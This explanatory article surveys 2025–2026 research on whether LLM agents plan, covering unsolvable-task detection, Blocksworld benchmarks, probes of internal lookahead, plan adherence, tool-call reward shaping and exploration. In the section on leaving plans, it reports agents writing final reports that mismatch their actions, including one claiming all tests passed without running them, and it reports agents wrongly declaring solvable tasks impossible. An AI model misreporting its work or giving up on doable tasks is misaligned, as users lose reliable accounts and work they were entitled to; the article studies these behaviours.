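An agent that looks ahead should sometimes find that the goal cannot be reached. Ten of the tasks that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues set have no solution. In one delivery task, for instance, they removed the only truck in the destination city. In 360 attempts at the impossible tasks, the models correctly said that the task was impossible 32 times (8.9%). More than half of the correct answers given in advance were for a single task, in which no gripper could pick up a ball. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, the models wrongly said that the task was impossible once.

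Claude Haiku 4.5 more often made the opposite error of giving up too early. When acting one step at a time, it declared six Blocksworld problems unsolvable and stopped, but it solved four of them when it wrote whole plans. An agent may therefore give up without having found an obstacle, or keep going without having found a route to the goal.

Unsolvable problems are hard to recognise partly because one valid plan proves that a problem has a solution, but proving that it has none means ruling out every possible plan or finding a general reason why they all fail. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, still recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems in earlier research cited by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues.

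Most agent benchmarks, such as the MADQA document-search test, don't test whether agents can recognise an impossible task and stop, because every task has an answer and stopping early earns nothing. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes how to build a test for this by taking tasks that agents can solve, removing something that success depends on, and checking whether the agent recognises the problem and stops.

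### Planning problems with the names removed

Frontier models perform very differently from these older and smaller ones. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested them on 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. The largest Blocksworld problems have 477 blocks. The models had no tools and had to write each plan in full, and a separate program checked every action. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per problem.

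The researchers also replaced every name with a random string to block recall. This doesn't affect a classical planner, because it uses only the formal relations between the names. A 2026 revision of the study added Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
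| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (older classical planner) | 204 | 204 |

Random names don't completely prevent recall. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, for example by identifying a renamed grid of pushable boxes as the puzzle Sokoban. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, because with random names it solved seven fewer problems in total across the four domains it recognised and seven fewer across the other four.

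Gemini did much better in some domains than in others. It solved all 45 problems in one domain where the solution is repetitive, but only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where LAMA solved 34, and 15 of 45 in Sokoban, where the best planner solved 22. Classical planners also have domains that suit them. Using whichever of the three tested planners did best in each domain would have solved 253 problems, more than Gemini. The planners also need far less computation, since they run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds.

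Replacing names lowers a weaker model's success much more. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with progressively more names replaced. Its success fell from 67.5% with ordinary names to 40.0% with all of them replaced, although the shortest solutions had not changed. With only 40 problems, the size of the drop is uncertain, but it is much larger than Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop of about 6% across the competition domains.

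Recent models also differ in how well they plan without help. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, working alone, solved about 97% of problems in four sets from PlanBench, an older planning benchmark. Two of those sets use disguised names. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but it solved every problem in three of the sets when used with a system that organises the work around a formal planning language. PlanBench is easier than the competition problems; its Blocksworld tasks, for example, have at most five blocks.

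### How a frontier model finds long plans

A long plan need not come from a search through many alternatives. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a study from Google DeepMind, examined how Gemini 3 Pro solves Blocksworld problems in which the shortest plan has a simple formula. The planner has to build one tower from a set T of target blocks, most of which lie under other blocks. If depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b, the shortest plan takes

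C = 2 × (sum of depth(b) over all b in T) + 2 × (|T| − 1)

actions. Each covering block takes one action to lift and one to put on the table, and each target except the base takes one to lift and one to stack. In one example with 50 blocks, block 3 has seven blocks on top of it and block 16 has three, and the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. The shortest plan takes 2 × (7 + 3) + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

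The model receives the starting arrangement as a shuffled list of facts about which block is on which. Summaries of its reasoning show it tracing and listing the blocks above each target, then writing the moves in order. It used about 47 tokens of reasoning per action, or roughly 1,000 for the 22-action plan, and this rate stayed the same as the problems grew. A search through alternatives would normally need more reasoning per action on larger problems, so the steady rate suggests that the model applied one method from start to finish.

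Rewriting the problems as changes to an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or towers, made the model fail on smaller problems, but it still found the shortest plans for some very large ones. So it had not simply memorised the words of Blocksworld, although it may have recognised the structure.

Bohnet and colleagues' own counts do not support their description of Gemini 3 Pro's plans as following the theoretical minimum with near-perfect precision. On problems with an increasing number of targets, one per tower, the model produced a valid plan about 58% of the time and a shortest plan only 21% of the time. When each tower held two targets, so that the model could no longer treat the towers separately, it still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share of shortest plans fell to 10%, and valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The model seems to have had a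 good method for the separable problems and a cruder one for the rest.

These results are strong evidence that some frontier models can plan, and they outweigh the failures of GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 as evidence of what language models can do. They are weaker evidence of how agents behave. In formal planning, the model receives every rule at the start and must produce a complete plan, so it can't try an action to see what happens. An agent with tools can, and the older models did so even though they could have planned first. The best evidence that frontier agents also plan while acting is GPT-6 Astra's notes and low move counts in ARC-AGI-3.

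### Lookahead inside the model

Researchers can also look for plans in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They often train a probe, a small program that tries to predict the model's later output from its current activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why a successful probe does not prove planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of the coming numbers, even though the model needs no plan to continue the series.

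They therefore set two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to produce that word later, and the same representation must shape the words in between so that they lead up to that word. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that a probe can detect from internal sites that change the output when researchers alter them.

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". To write "an" rather than "a", the model has to anticipate the next word. Only the largest model chose "an" reliably. In that model, they found features (patterns of activation with a recognisable meaning) that represented "accountant". Switching such features off made the models less likely to write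 "an". When a model had failed, amplifying them fivefold made the correct article much more likely, even in some of the smaller models.

This is real lookahead, but it reaches only one word ahead. The same models looked ahead much less when they wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. They stored the rhyme sound from the end of the first line and retrieved it near the end of the second. When the researchers substituted another sound, the larger models often rhymed with the new one, but the earlier words in the line led up to the rhyme no better than before. By contrast, Lindsey and colleagues had found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the word "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line about hunger that led up to it.

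Other studies also find short horizons. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that activations in Llama and Qwen models predict the next items in a sequence, but predict later items much less well. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) finds that activations during step-by-step reasoning mainly support the next step, although on simple tasks they may already contain a rough idea of the answer. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) finds that the horizon depends on the task, and that models keep some information about correct continuations they did not choose.

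A model that looks only a few steps ahead internally could still produce the long plans in Blocksworld. When it reasons in text, it can write down each intermediate result and read it back, so it doesn't need to hold 200 steps in its activations at once.

The most direct internal evidence on whether agents look ahead when choosing moves comes from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which studied GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated towards a goal. The best probe of the model's internal activations predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four possible moves. It predicted the next five moves in order 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Larger probes did not do consistently better, which suggests that the probes were detecting the model's intended moves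 and not solving the navigation problem themselves. But an agent heading for a goal often moves in the same direction several times in a row, so a probe that detected only the general direction would also do much better than random guessing.

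## Do agents carry out the plans they write?

Agents often don't carry out their plans step by step. In tests of three open-weight models from September 2026, agents that wrote a plan and were then free to act completed every step in order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of task. They often dropped or changed steps without doing worse, and a harness that held them to a fixed plan sometimes lowered their success rate.

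### Plans given and plans enforced

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, which are all much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The tasks came from four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household chores in a simulated home), SWE-bench Verified (software repair), and WebArena and Mind2Web (both on websites). Each model worked under three conditions:

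- With no plan, the agent simply chose one action at a time.
- With a plan given, the model first wrote a plan, which stayed in view while the agent chose its actions as before.
- With a plan enforced, the model chose a type of plan and the harness ran the task in the way that type requires.

The agents used four types of planning. With a fixed plan, the harness carried out the steps in order and never revised them. With a sequential plan, the model could revise the remaining steps after each result. A hierarchical plan split the task into subgoals for separate workers. With search, the model wrote up to four different plans, the harness tried each from a fresh start, and a judge model picked the most promising attempt without seeing the official result.

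### How often agents kept their plans

A program checked the runs in which the agent had a plan but nothing enforced it. The program ignored any text that did not describe an action, then looked for an action by the agent that matched each remaining step in purpose and target. The agent counted as following its plan only if every step had a match in the planned order, but it could take other actions in between. One agent planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine, and it could visit two countertops to find the mug without breaking the plan. The program did not check whether the actions worked.

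| Share of runs that kept the plan | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The 22–45% range in the study's abstract excludes the WebArena results and Gemma's result on software repair. Oota and colleagues attribute the higher WebArena figures to shorter plans, but the WebArena plans in their table average 5.1 to 6.7 steps, no shorter than those on Mind2Web.

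Agents kept long plans less often than short ones, partly because a single missed step breaks the whole plan. If an agent carries out each step with probability p, it keeps a plan of n steps with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.77, that is about 31% for plans of 4–5 steps, 18% for 6–7 steps and 10% for 8–10 steps. On Mind2Web, Qwen kept 31.5%, 17.9% and 8.6% of its plans at these lengths, so it was about as reliable at each step of a long plan as of a short one. On ALFWorld's household tasks, the share it kept fell much faster, from 36.5% to 9.5% to 1.2%, so long plans there must have had some further problem. Agents may have used up their 24 allowed actions looking for objects.

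Some plans counted as broken may have worked as intended. DeepSeek chose a sequential plan for at least 107 of the 134 household tasks. Its instructions allowed the agent to revise such a plan as it went, but the checker still required every original step. People also find these cases hard to judge. Two annotators who read 100 household runs agreed on only 71% of them (kappa 0.35), and the checker agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other.

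### What enforcement changed

Giving an agent a plan without enforcing it made little difference to its success rate. Enforcing the best type of plan raised DeepSeek's success rate from 48% to 92% on household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repair. The table also includes results for a fixed plan enforced by the harness.

| Tasks and model | No plan | Plan given | Fixed plan enforced | Best type enforced |
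|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 91.8% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 53.5% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 79.6% (search) |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 11.2% | 15.3% | 51.5% | 60.0% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 17.9% | 22.3% | 30.3% | 33.0% (hierarchical) |
| SWE-bench, Gemma | 12.7% | 12.6% | 24.7% | 29.0% (hierarchical) |
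| WebArena, DeepSeek | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 58.0% (search) |
| WebArena, Qwen | 33.2% | 33.8% | 36.4% | 57.7% (search) |
| WebArena, Gemma | 31.8% | 30.4% | 29.0% | 37.8% (hierarchical) |

A fixed plan helped Gemma on household tasks and software repair, but it raised Qwen's success on household tasks by only one point and lowered DeepSeek's score on WebArena by ten points. It should have helped more if agents failed mainly because they strayed from good plans. In all nine rows, the best type was one that divides up the work or tries several plans.

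Agents also succeeded without finishing the plans that the harness enforced. With hierarchical plans, DeepSeek solved 84% of household tasks but completed the whole plan in only 37%. On software repair, where hierarchical plans worked best, it completed about 2 of nearly 14 planned steps per task. Finishing the plan therefore can't explain the improvement. Dividing the task into subgoals may have helped, and so may the extra model calls that hierarchical plans require.

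### How much plain retries explain

The 92% for household tasks came from the search type, which made an average of 3.3 attempts per task. To measure how much the extra attempts helped without plans, the researchers ran DeepSeek three times with no plan and had the same judge choose among the runs. Success rose from 44.0% to 52.6%, and would have reached 60.0% with a perfect judge. Retries explain at most about a third of the rise from 44% to 92%. Rival plans probably helped because they sent the agent to different places. In one task, the first plan sent it to look for a tomato in the fridge, and the second sent it to the countertop.

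On software repair, the search type had no such advantage. It solved 40.0% of the tasks with DeepSeek and 29.6% with Qwen, while three runs without a plan, combined with a judge, solved 41.0% and 30.4%.

Retries also explain most of the apparent benefit of matching the type of plan to the task. With search alone, Qwen succeeded on 79.6% of household tasks. Picking a successful plan type for each task in hindsight would raise that to 92.5%, but it also gives the agent several chances at each task. When Qwen used search three times, at least one run succeeded on 94.0% of tasks. Across ALFWorld, Mind2Web and software repair, three runs of the best single type came within 2.7 percentage points of the hindsight result or beat it.

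The models showed no skill at choosing a type themselves. The researchers shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, keeping the number of times it chose each type the same. The real choices did between 2.5 points worse and 0.9 points better than the shuffled ones, differences that are within the range of chance.

### Why better plans did not succeed more often

A judge model scored the household plans from 0 to 3 without seeing how they turned out. DeepSeek's sequential plans scored higher on average than its search plans (2.84 versus 2.53), but it solved fewer tasks with them (64% versus 91%). Within each type of plan, the correlation between a plan's score and success never exceeded 0.18.

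Most plans scored close to the maximum, so any correlation would have been hard to detect. Qwen's search plans had the lowest average score, 1.94, and also the highest correlations. The judge also had no information about where the objects were. A plan to take a mug from the countertop is sensible and well ordered, but it fails if the mug is in a cupboard and the agent doesn't adapt. Much of the difficulty in these tasks is finding objects, which depends on what the agent does after its first guess is wrong.

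### Training an agent to decide when to plan

An agent that adapts has to decide when its plan needs replacing. Paglieri and colleagues, whose *Learning When to Plan* first appeared in September 2025, trained a model to make this decision. In their account, an agent in situation c with plan p should write a new plan p′ when the expected gain exceeds the cost:

E[V(c, p′) − V(c, p)] > C(text) + C(delay) + C(noise).

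V is the reward the agent can expect from then on, and noise is the cost of changing plans too often. The agent does not calculate any of this, but training is supposed to teach it to act as if it did.

Models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan either at every step or never. The researchers therefore had Llama-3.3-70B play 1,024 games of Crafter, replanning every 2 to 12 steps, and trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to imitate its plans and moves. They then had the smaller model play the game itself and trained it on its score with reinforcement learning. On each turn, it could write a new plan before moving or simply move.

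| Model and training | When it planned | Score | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no extra training | Every fourth step | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement only | When it chose | 0.210 | 10,819 |
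| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation and reinforcement | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation and reinforcement | When it chose | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The large model used more than three times as much text when it planned at every step as when it planned at every fourth step, and it scored lower. In the researchers' graph-search puzzle, the agent that planned at every step also went straight back to the place it had just left more often than the other agents did. Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in Crafter with constant planning, but this was partly because it sometimes confused the markers around a plan with other markers from its training.

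With reinforcement learning alone, the small model did better when it never planned. After imitation training, planning helped, and the small model slightly outscored the large one while writing 85% less text. GPT-5 mini, acting as judge, found that the small model still completed only 20% of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16% before reinforcement learning, and had a good reason for 41% of its new plans, up from 35%.

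The trained agent could follow better plans than it could write. When a person wrote its plans, it collected a diamond, the game's final goal, after about 20 attempts. No agent collected one on its own. The person told it to find iron, find a site for a crafting table and a furnace, place them close together, and then make an iron pickaxe and dig.

A variant of the training penalized the agent for each token of its plans. The agent wrote fewer and shorter plans but scored about the same. The researchers suggest that a well-trained agent may no longer need to write its plans down. If so, a missing plan is only weak evidence that the agent isn't planning.

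Later work has focused more on improving plans than on when an agent should write one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) also trains models by imitation and then reinforcement, on travel planning. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey from August, warns that an agent may commit early to a plan it can't carry out. It describes Plan-and-Act, a system that trains a separate planning model on successful runs, each labelled with a workable plan that would have led to it.

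### Coding agents that receive a plan

Many coding harnesses give the agent a ready-made plan, which is to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, patch the code, and validate the patch. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) varied this plan and examined 21,120 runs by GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small.

The compliance score is the geometric mean of three shares: the planned phases that occur, the planned phases that first occur in the right order, and the phases carried out that belong to the plan. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits carries out two of the four planned phases, both in order, and adds no others. Its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.63.

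All four models repaired fewer faults without the plan, even the DeepSeek models, which had often ignored parts of it. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied more in the runs that succeeded, but GPT-5 mini complied slightly more in the runs that failed. This last difference could be due to chance. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy faults and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

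Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, although only DeepSeek-V3 clearly followed the plan more closely. The reminders may have helped by bringing agents back from side issues, whether or not they then followed each phase of the plan.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that a plan with a missing phase is worse than no plan. DeepSeek-R1's results probably exaggerate this effect, because R1 was evidently sensitive to almost any change in its instructions. It wrote malformed tool calls on 349 of 497 tasks when the plan left out the reproduction test, and on 413 when the plan only added a summary at the end.

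Following the plan could also cause failures. An agent given the standard plan failed to repair some faults because it wrote incorrect reproduction tests and then kept patching the code to satisfy them. Without the plan, the same model skipped the tests and repaired the faults. However, it may have seen the solutions in training, since these faults are public.

### When leaving a plan is a fault

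In ordinary use, departures from plans seem mostly harmless. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents, mainly Claude Code, on their own projects. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, agents dropped 27.7% of the planned steps on average. Developers were no more likely to change an agent's code afterwards when the agent had strayed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 1.35).

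The measure sorted plans and actions into only six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands, so an agent that planned to edit one file but edited another still counted as following its plan. Agents probably departed from the details of their plans more often than the 27.7% figure suggests.

Whether an agent is wrong to depart from its plan depends on what it has learned since making it. In one Crafter game, the trained agent sensibly broke off its work to look for food because its supplies were low. In another, it planned to make an iron pickaxe and noted that this required a furnace. It then collected the iron and tried to make the pickaxe with no furnace in reach, although nothing had happened to make the furnace unnecessary. A coding agent can reasonably skip the reproduction test when the bug report already identifies the faulty line, but if it skips validation, nobody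 knows whether the patch works.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) notes that on long tasks, agents may also replan because of faulty observations. It proposes a "task contract" that records the required outcome, the limits and the evidence needed to show success before work begins. The agent may then change its plan freely, but its work must still meet the standard set in the contract.

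The developer also needs to know that the plan changed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared each agent's final report with its plan and with the log of its actions. When agents had followed their plans, the reports tended to match the log. The further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled that plan. The comparison is rough, because a typical report made only four claims about a session of 59 actions. But some reports were plainly wrong. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files but never run them.

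## Why do agents fall back on trial?

Researchers have proposed four main causes: training that doesn't penalize extra actions, a preference for whatever has worked best so far, a faulty world model, and lost memory. Lost memory has the clearest experimental support. Most of the experiments used models weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. Agents also sometimes use trial because it is the best available method for the task.

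### Training that puts no price on actions

Developers often train agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer after 20 calls earns as much as one after 3. Suppose an agent is 80% likely to be right, and one more search would raise that to 81%. The search would increase the agent's expected reward, however slow or expensive it is.

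In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of this in 221 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B at GAIA, a set of questions that require several tools. A judge model marked the tool calls that an agent could have deleted or merged without losing the evidence for its answer. These made up 68.0% of all calls, and at least one appeared in 85.7% of the smaller model's attempts and 80.2% of the larger one's. Ye and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the cause is training rather than either model's competence. This inference is weak because the two models belong to the same family and may share other faults.

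They then trained the models with a price on calls. A correct answer earns

R = 1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u)), where u is the number of calls divided by the budget, plus the share of the needed evidence that the agent never found.

The tanh function runs from −1 to 1, so the reward stays between 0.5 and 1.5. The budget is an estimate of how many calls the task needs, fixed before training, and γ sets how steeply the penalty for calls rises. A repeated call counts twice. A wrong answer earns a little credit for evidence found, but always less than a correct one.

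With a budget of 4 and γ = 1, an agent that finds all the evidence and answers correctly earns 1.23 after 2 calls, 1.00 after 4 and 0.62 after 8. A fifth call lowers the reward from 1.00 to 0.88. Ignoring the credit for wrong answers, the agent that is 80% likely to be right after four calls should now search again only if the fifth would raise its chances above about 91%.

After training, the user can ask for low or high effort with a tag in the prompt. The table shows success and the average number of calls on GAIA.

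| Model | Before | After, low effort | After, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

For the 9B model at low effort, more than half the reduction in calls came from attempts that had previously reached the 20-call limit, nearly all of which had failed. The share of attempts reaching the limit fell from 15.6% to 1.4%. The judge classed 58% of the eliminated calls as repeats, 20% as bringing nothing new, and 21% as necessary. Calls also fell by 57.5% on the 37 questions that the agent answered correctly in every run both before and after training, so it was not simply giving up.

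Stating a call budget in the prompt, with no training, did not have this effect. The 9B model made slightly more calls than before (8.5), and its success rate fell to 35.4%.

The penalty could also remove too much. On four other question sets, where most questions need only two linked facts, the 9B model became less accurate at both effort settings. On 2Wiki, one of the four, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort. The 4B and 27B models had no significant losses.

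Ye and colleagues did not compare their models with one trained on the same tasks without an incentive for efficiency, so some of the improvement may come from the extra practice. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims against figures such as charts, did isolate the effect of such an incentive. Adding a reward for efficiency, with the other rewards unchanged, cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points on two test sets. But an agent that makes about one call per example has little opportunity for long trial and error.

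### When the same training reduces tool use

Training on final answers alone made agents call tools less in several visual tasks, so the lack of a penalty for tool calls is not enough by itself to cause extra calls. The agent in *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) started at about 0.63 tool calls per example and settled at 0.10 to 0.12 within 300 training steps. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that tool use collapsed towards zero under standard reinforcement learning while accuracy improved.

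A model can often answer a question about an image by looking at it, so a tool call may add little or even introduce an error. In web research, the agent can't find the answer without searching, and another search often helps. A reward for the final answer favours whatever number of calls makes success more likely, so agents should learn to make more calls only where extra calls help.

Rewards for intermediate progress can also encourage extra actions. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewarding every tool call, useful or not, led to many redundant calls. Heavy tool use can continue even after training stops rewarding it. The paper's full training method rewarded tool use in the first stage and only correct answers in the second. The model still made 3 to 5 calls per example in the second stage, while a model that had skipped the first stage made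 about one.

*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) identifies a similar problem with rewarding an agent for each required step it covers, because extra calls raise the chance of a match. It adds a penalty that applies only when the agent exceeds one and a half times the number of calls in the reference solution, so a 4-call task allows 6. Step rewards can also reduce trial if they account for redundancy. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites EVO-RAG, a system that scores each retrieval step for relevance, redundancy and efficiency, and that answered multi-step questions better with fewer steps.

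Penalizing tool calls too heavily can stop agents from using tools at all. An earlier method, OTC, compares each attempt with the shortest correct one in its group, so the target gets shorter as the agent's attempts do. When Ye and colleagues trained the 27B model this way, its tool use fell to 0.01 calls per attempt. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can cause this because the agent never learns when a tool helps.

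*AdaTIR* (2026) also reports that OTC lowered accuracy. Its own method, which accounts for problem difficulty, cut calls by 44.4% and raised accuracy by 6.6 points on competition mathematics problems. That comparison allowed OTC three calls and AdaTIR one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of how the two methods discourage calls. OTC's efficiency reward helped in *ToolSciVer*, so its effect evidently depends on the task and the model.

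### A built-in lean towards acting

Some models call tools too readily even when they have only a single decision to make. *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on requests that sometimes lacked necessary information. In one request, the user wanted to play a song on Spotify but didn't say which one. The models were good at calling a tool when they should, but much worse at asking for the missing details.

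The researchers found patterns of activation that accompany calling a tool and others that accompany asking. They then fitted

P(call) = σ(βm + β₀),

where m is the average strength of the calling patterns minus that of the asking patterns, and σ converts a number into a probability. If β₀ is 0, the model is equally likely to call or ask when the two are equally strong. In all six models β₀ was positive, so they favoured calling.

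The two sets contain different patterns, so equal strength need not mean equal evidence. Shi and colleagues obtained better evidence by shifting the activations just enough to cancel β₀. Accuracy on requests that needed no tool rose by 4 to 17 points in five of the six models, and the models remained nearly as good at making necessary tool calls. These models therefore seem to lean towards acting, but the experiment doesn't show which stage of training produced the lean or whether it leads to long runs of trial and error.

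### Choosing the best option so far

An agent that always takes the option with the best results so far rarely gathers the information it needs to plan well. This would explain why some agents keep trying variations on an early success, as GPT-5 did in the search tasks described earlier. It would not explain a thorough brute-force search, which requires trying options that look worse.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured how many options Gemma 2 models try. The models had 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and all were small models from 2024. On each of 50 turns, the model pressed one of several buttons. Each button gave a random reward around its own average, which the model didn't know. With ten buttons, the 2B model tried four on average and the two larger models tried about 6.5. They tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten turns.

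To find out whether the models lacked a good method or failed to use one, the researchers asked the 27B model to write out a standard rule called the upper confidence bound, calculate each button's value and then act on the result. In its usual form, the rule values a button at

x̄ + √(2 ln t / n),

where x̄ is its average payment, n is the number of times the agent has pressed it, and t is the number of turns so far. After 21 turns, a button that paid 0.5 on average over 20 presses is worth 1.05. A button that paid 0.3 on its only press is worth 2.77, so the rule picks it even though the other has paid more. A button that the agent has never pressed comes before both.

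The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of them (64% according to the study's introduction), it made what the study calls the greedy choice, pressing the button with the highest value among those already tried. Schmied and colleagues call this mismatch the knowing-doing gap. The greedy choice differs from the right one only when the right button is untried, so the gap is largely a failure to try new buttons.

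Another result supports this reading. When the agent had to try every button at the start, the 27B model did almost as well as the rule. It could use the information from those trials but did not gather it unless required to.

After further training by reinforcement learning on the payments they earned, the 2B and 9B models lost less money to bad choices. The 2B model tried 12% more of the buttons after 30,000 updates, although it had tried fewer after the first 10,000. An extra reward for pressing an untried button had a larger effect, raising the share it tried from 50% to 70%. Training also made the 2B model less likely to copy whichever action appeared most often in its record, even if that action paid badly. The 27B model mostly lacked this habit even without the training.

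The knowing-doing gap was measured in the 27B model, but only the two smaller models were trained, so their improvement is indirect evidence that training narrows the gap. The amount of text a model can write before each choice may also matter. Doubling that limit from 256 to 512 tokens during training brought the 2B model level with the trained 9B model.

Evidence from stronger models is mixed. GPT-5 stopped trying new things too early in some tests with minimal reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra could hardly have achieved its results in unfamiliar games if it were as reluctant to explore.

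### Losing track of the current state

To predict what an action will do, an agent needs to know how its environment works and what state the environment is in. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested whether agents lose track of the state before their actions start to fail. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini in three simulated environments, where the agents moved objects between containers, walked through rooms with locked doors, or chained tools that used other tools' outputs.

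At each step, one model call chose an action from a written description of the state, and another updated the description. The researchers could check the description against the true state, which the simulator held. They recorded a state failure when the description's average accuracy over recent steps fell below half, and an action failure at the first action the rules did not allow.

In failed runs near the difficulty at which success dropped, the state failure came first in 71% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and environment. Both failures came at the same step in most of the rest, and the action failure came first in at most 3%. The median lead was two steps. In the object puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5's description was 84% accurate three steps before its first disallowed action and 39% accurate when it took that action.

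Success fell abruptly as the puzzles grew. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved every object puzzle with a state size of 5 and none with a size of 20 or more. The researchers chose this puzzle for their main test partly because it had shown a large drop in a pilot, so it may not be typical. They also state that stronger models reach the boundary later, but they estimated it at about 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 14 for the more recent Claude Haiku 4.5.

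The order of failure fits the idea that lost state causes bad actions, but doesn't prove it. A stronger test would be to correct the description partway through a run and check whether the actions recovered. In the closest experiment, by Park and colleagues, GPT-4.1 succeeded far more often once the harness listed the visited cells and available nodes. Song and Cai also counted disallowed actions rather than attempts, so it is still a guess that agents respond to a lost state by trying more things.

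### Misjudging what an action will do

Some attempts suggest that an agent misunderstands how its environment works. *BuilderBench*, first published in October 2025 by Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, asks agents to build structures from blocks with a simulated robot arm. A later version tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The best agents solved over 90% of the easy tasks on average, but almost none of the 27 hard ones.

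One hard task is a T shape, with two cubes side by side on top of a third. Each upper cube's centre of mass is half a cube width from the middle, exactly above the edge of the base, so the cube topples. Turning the base by 45° solves this, because its corners then reach 0.71 cube widths from the middle.

In its first trial, Claude Opus 4.6 placed an upper cube directly on the base three times, and the cube fell each time. By the third trial, it was holding one upper cube in place with the gripper and had concluded that it could do no better. In its notes, it mentioned angling the blocks as a possible solution but called it unlikely. In other tasks, agents tried to put a block where there was already one.

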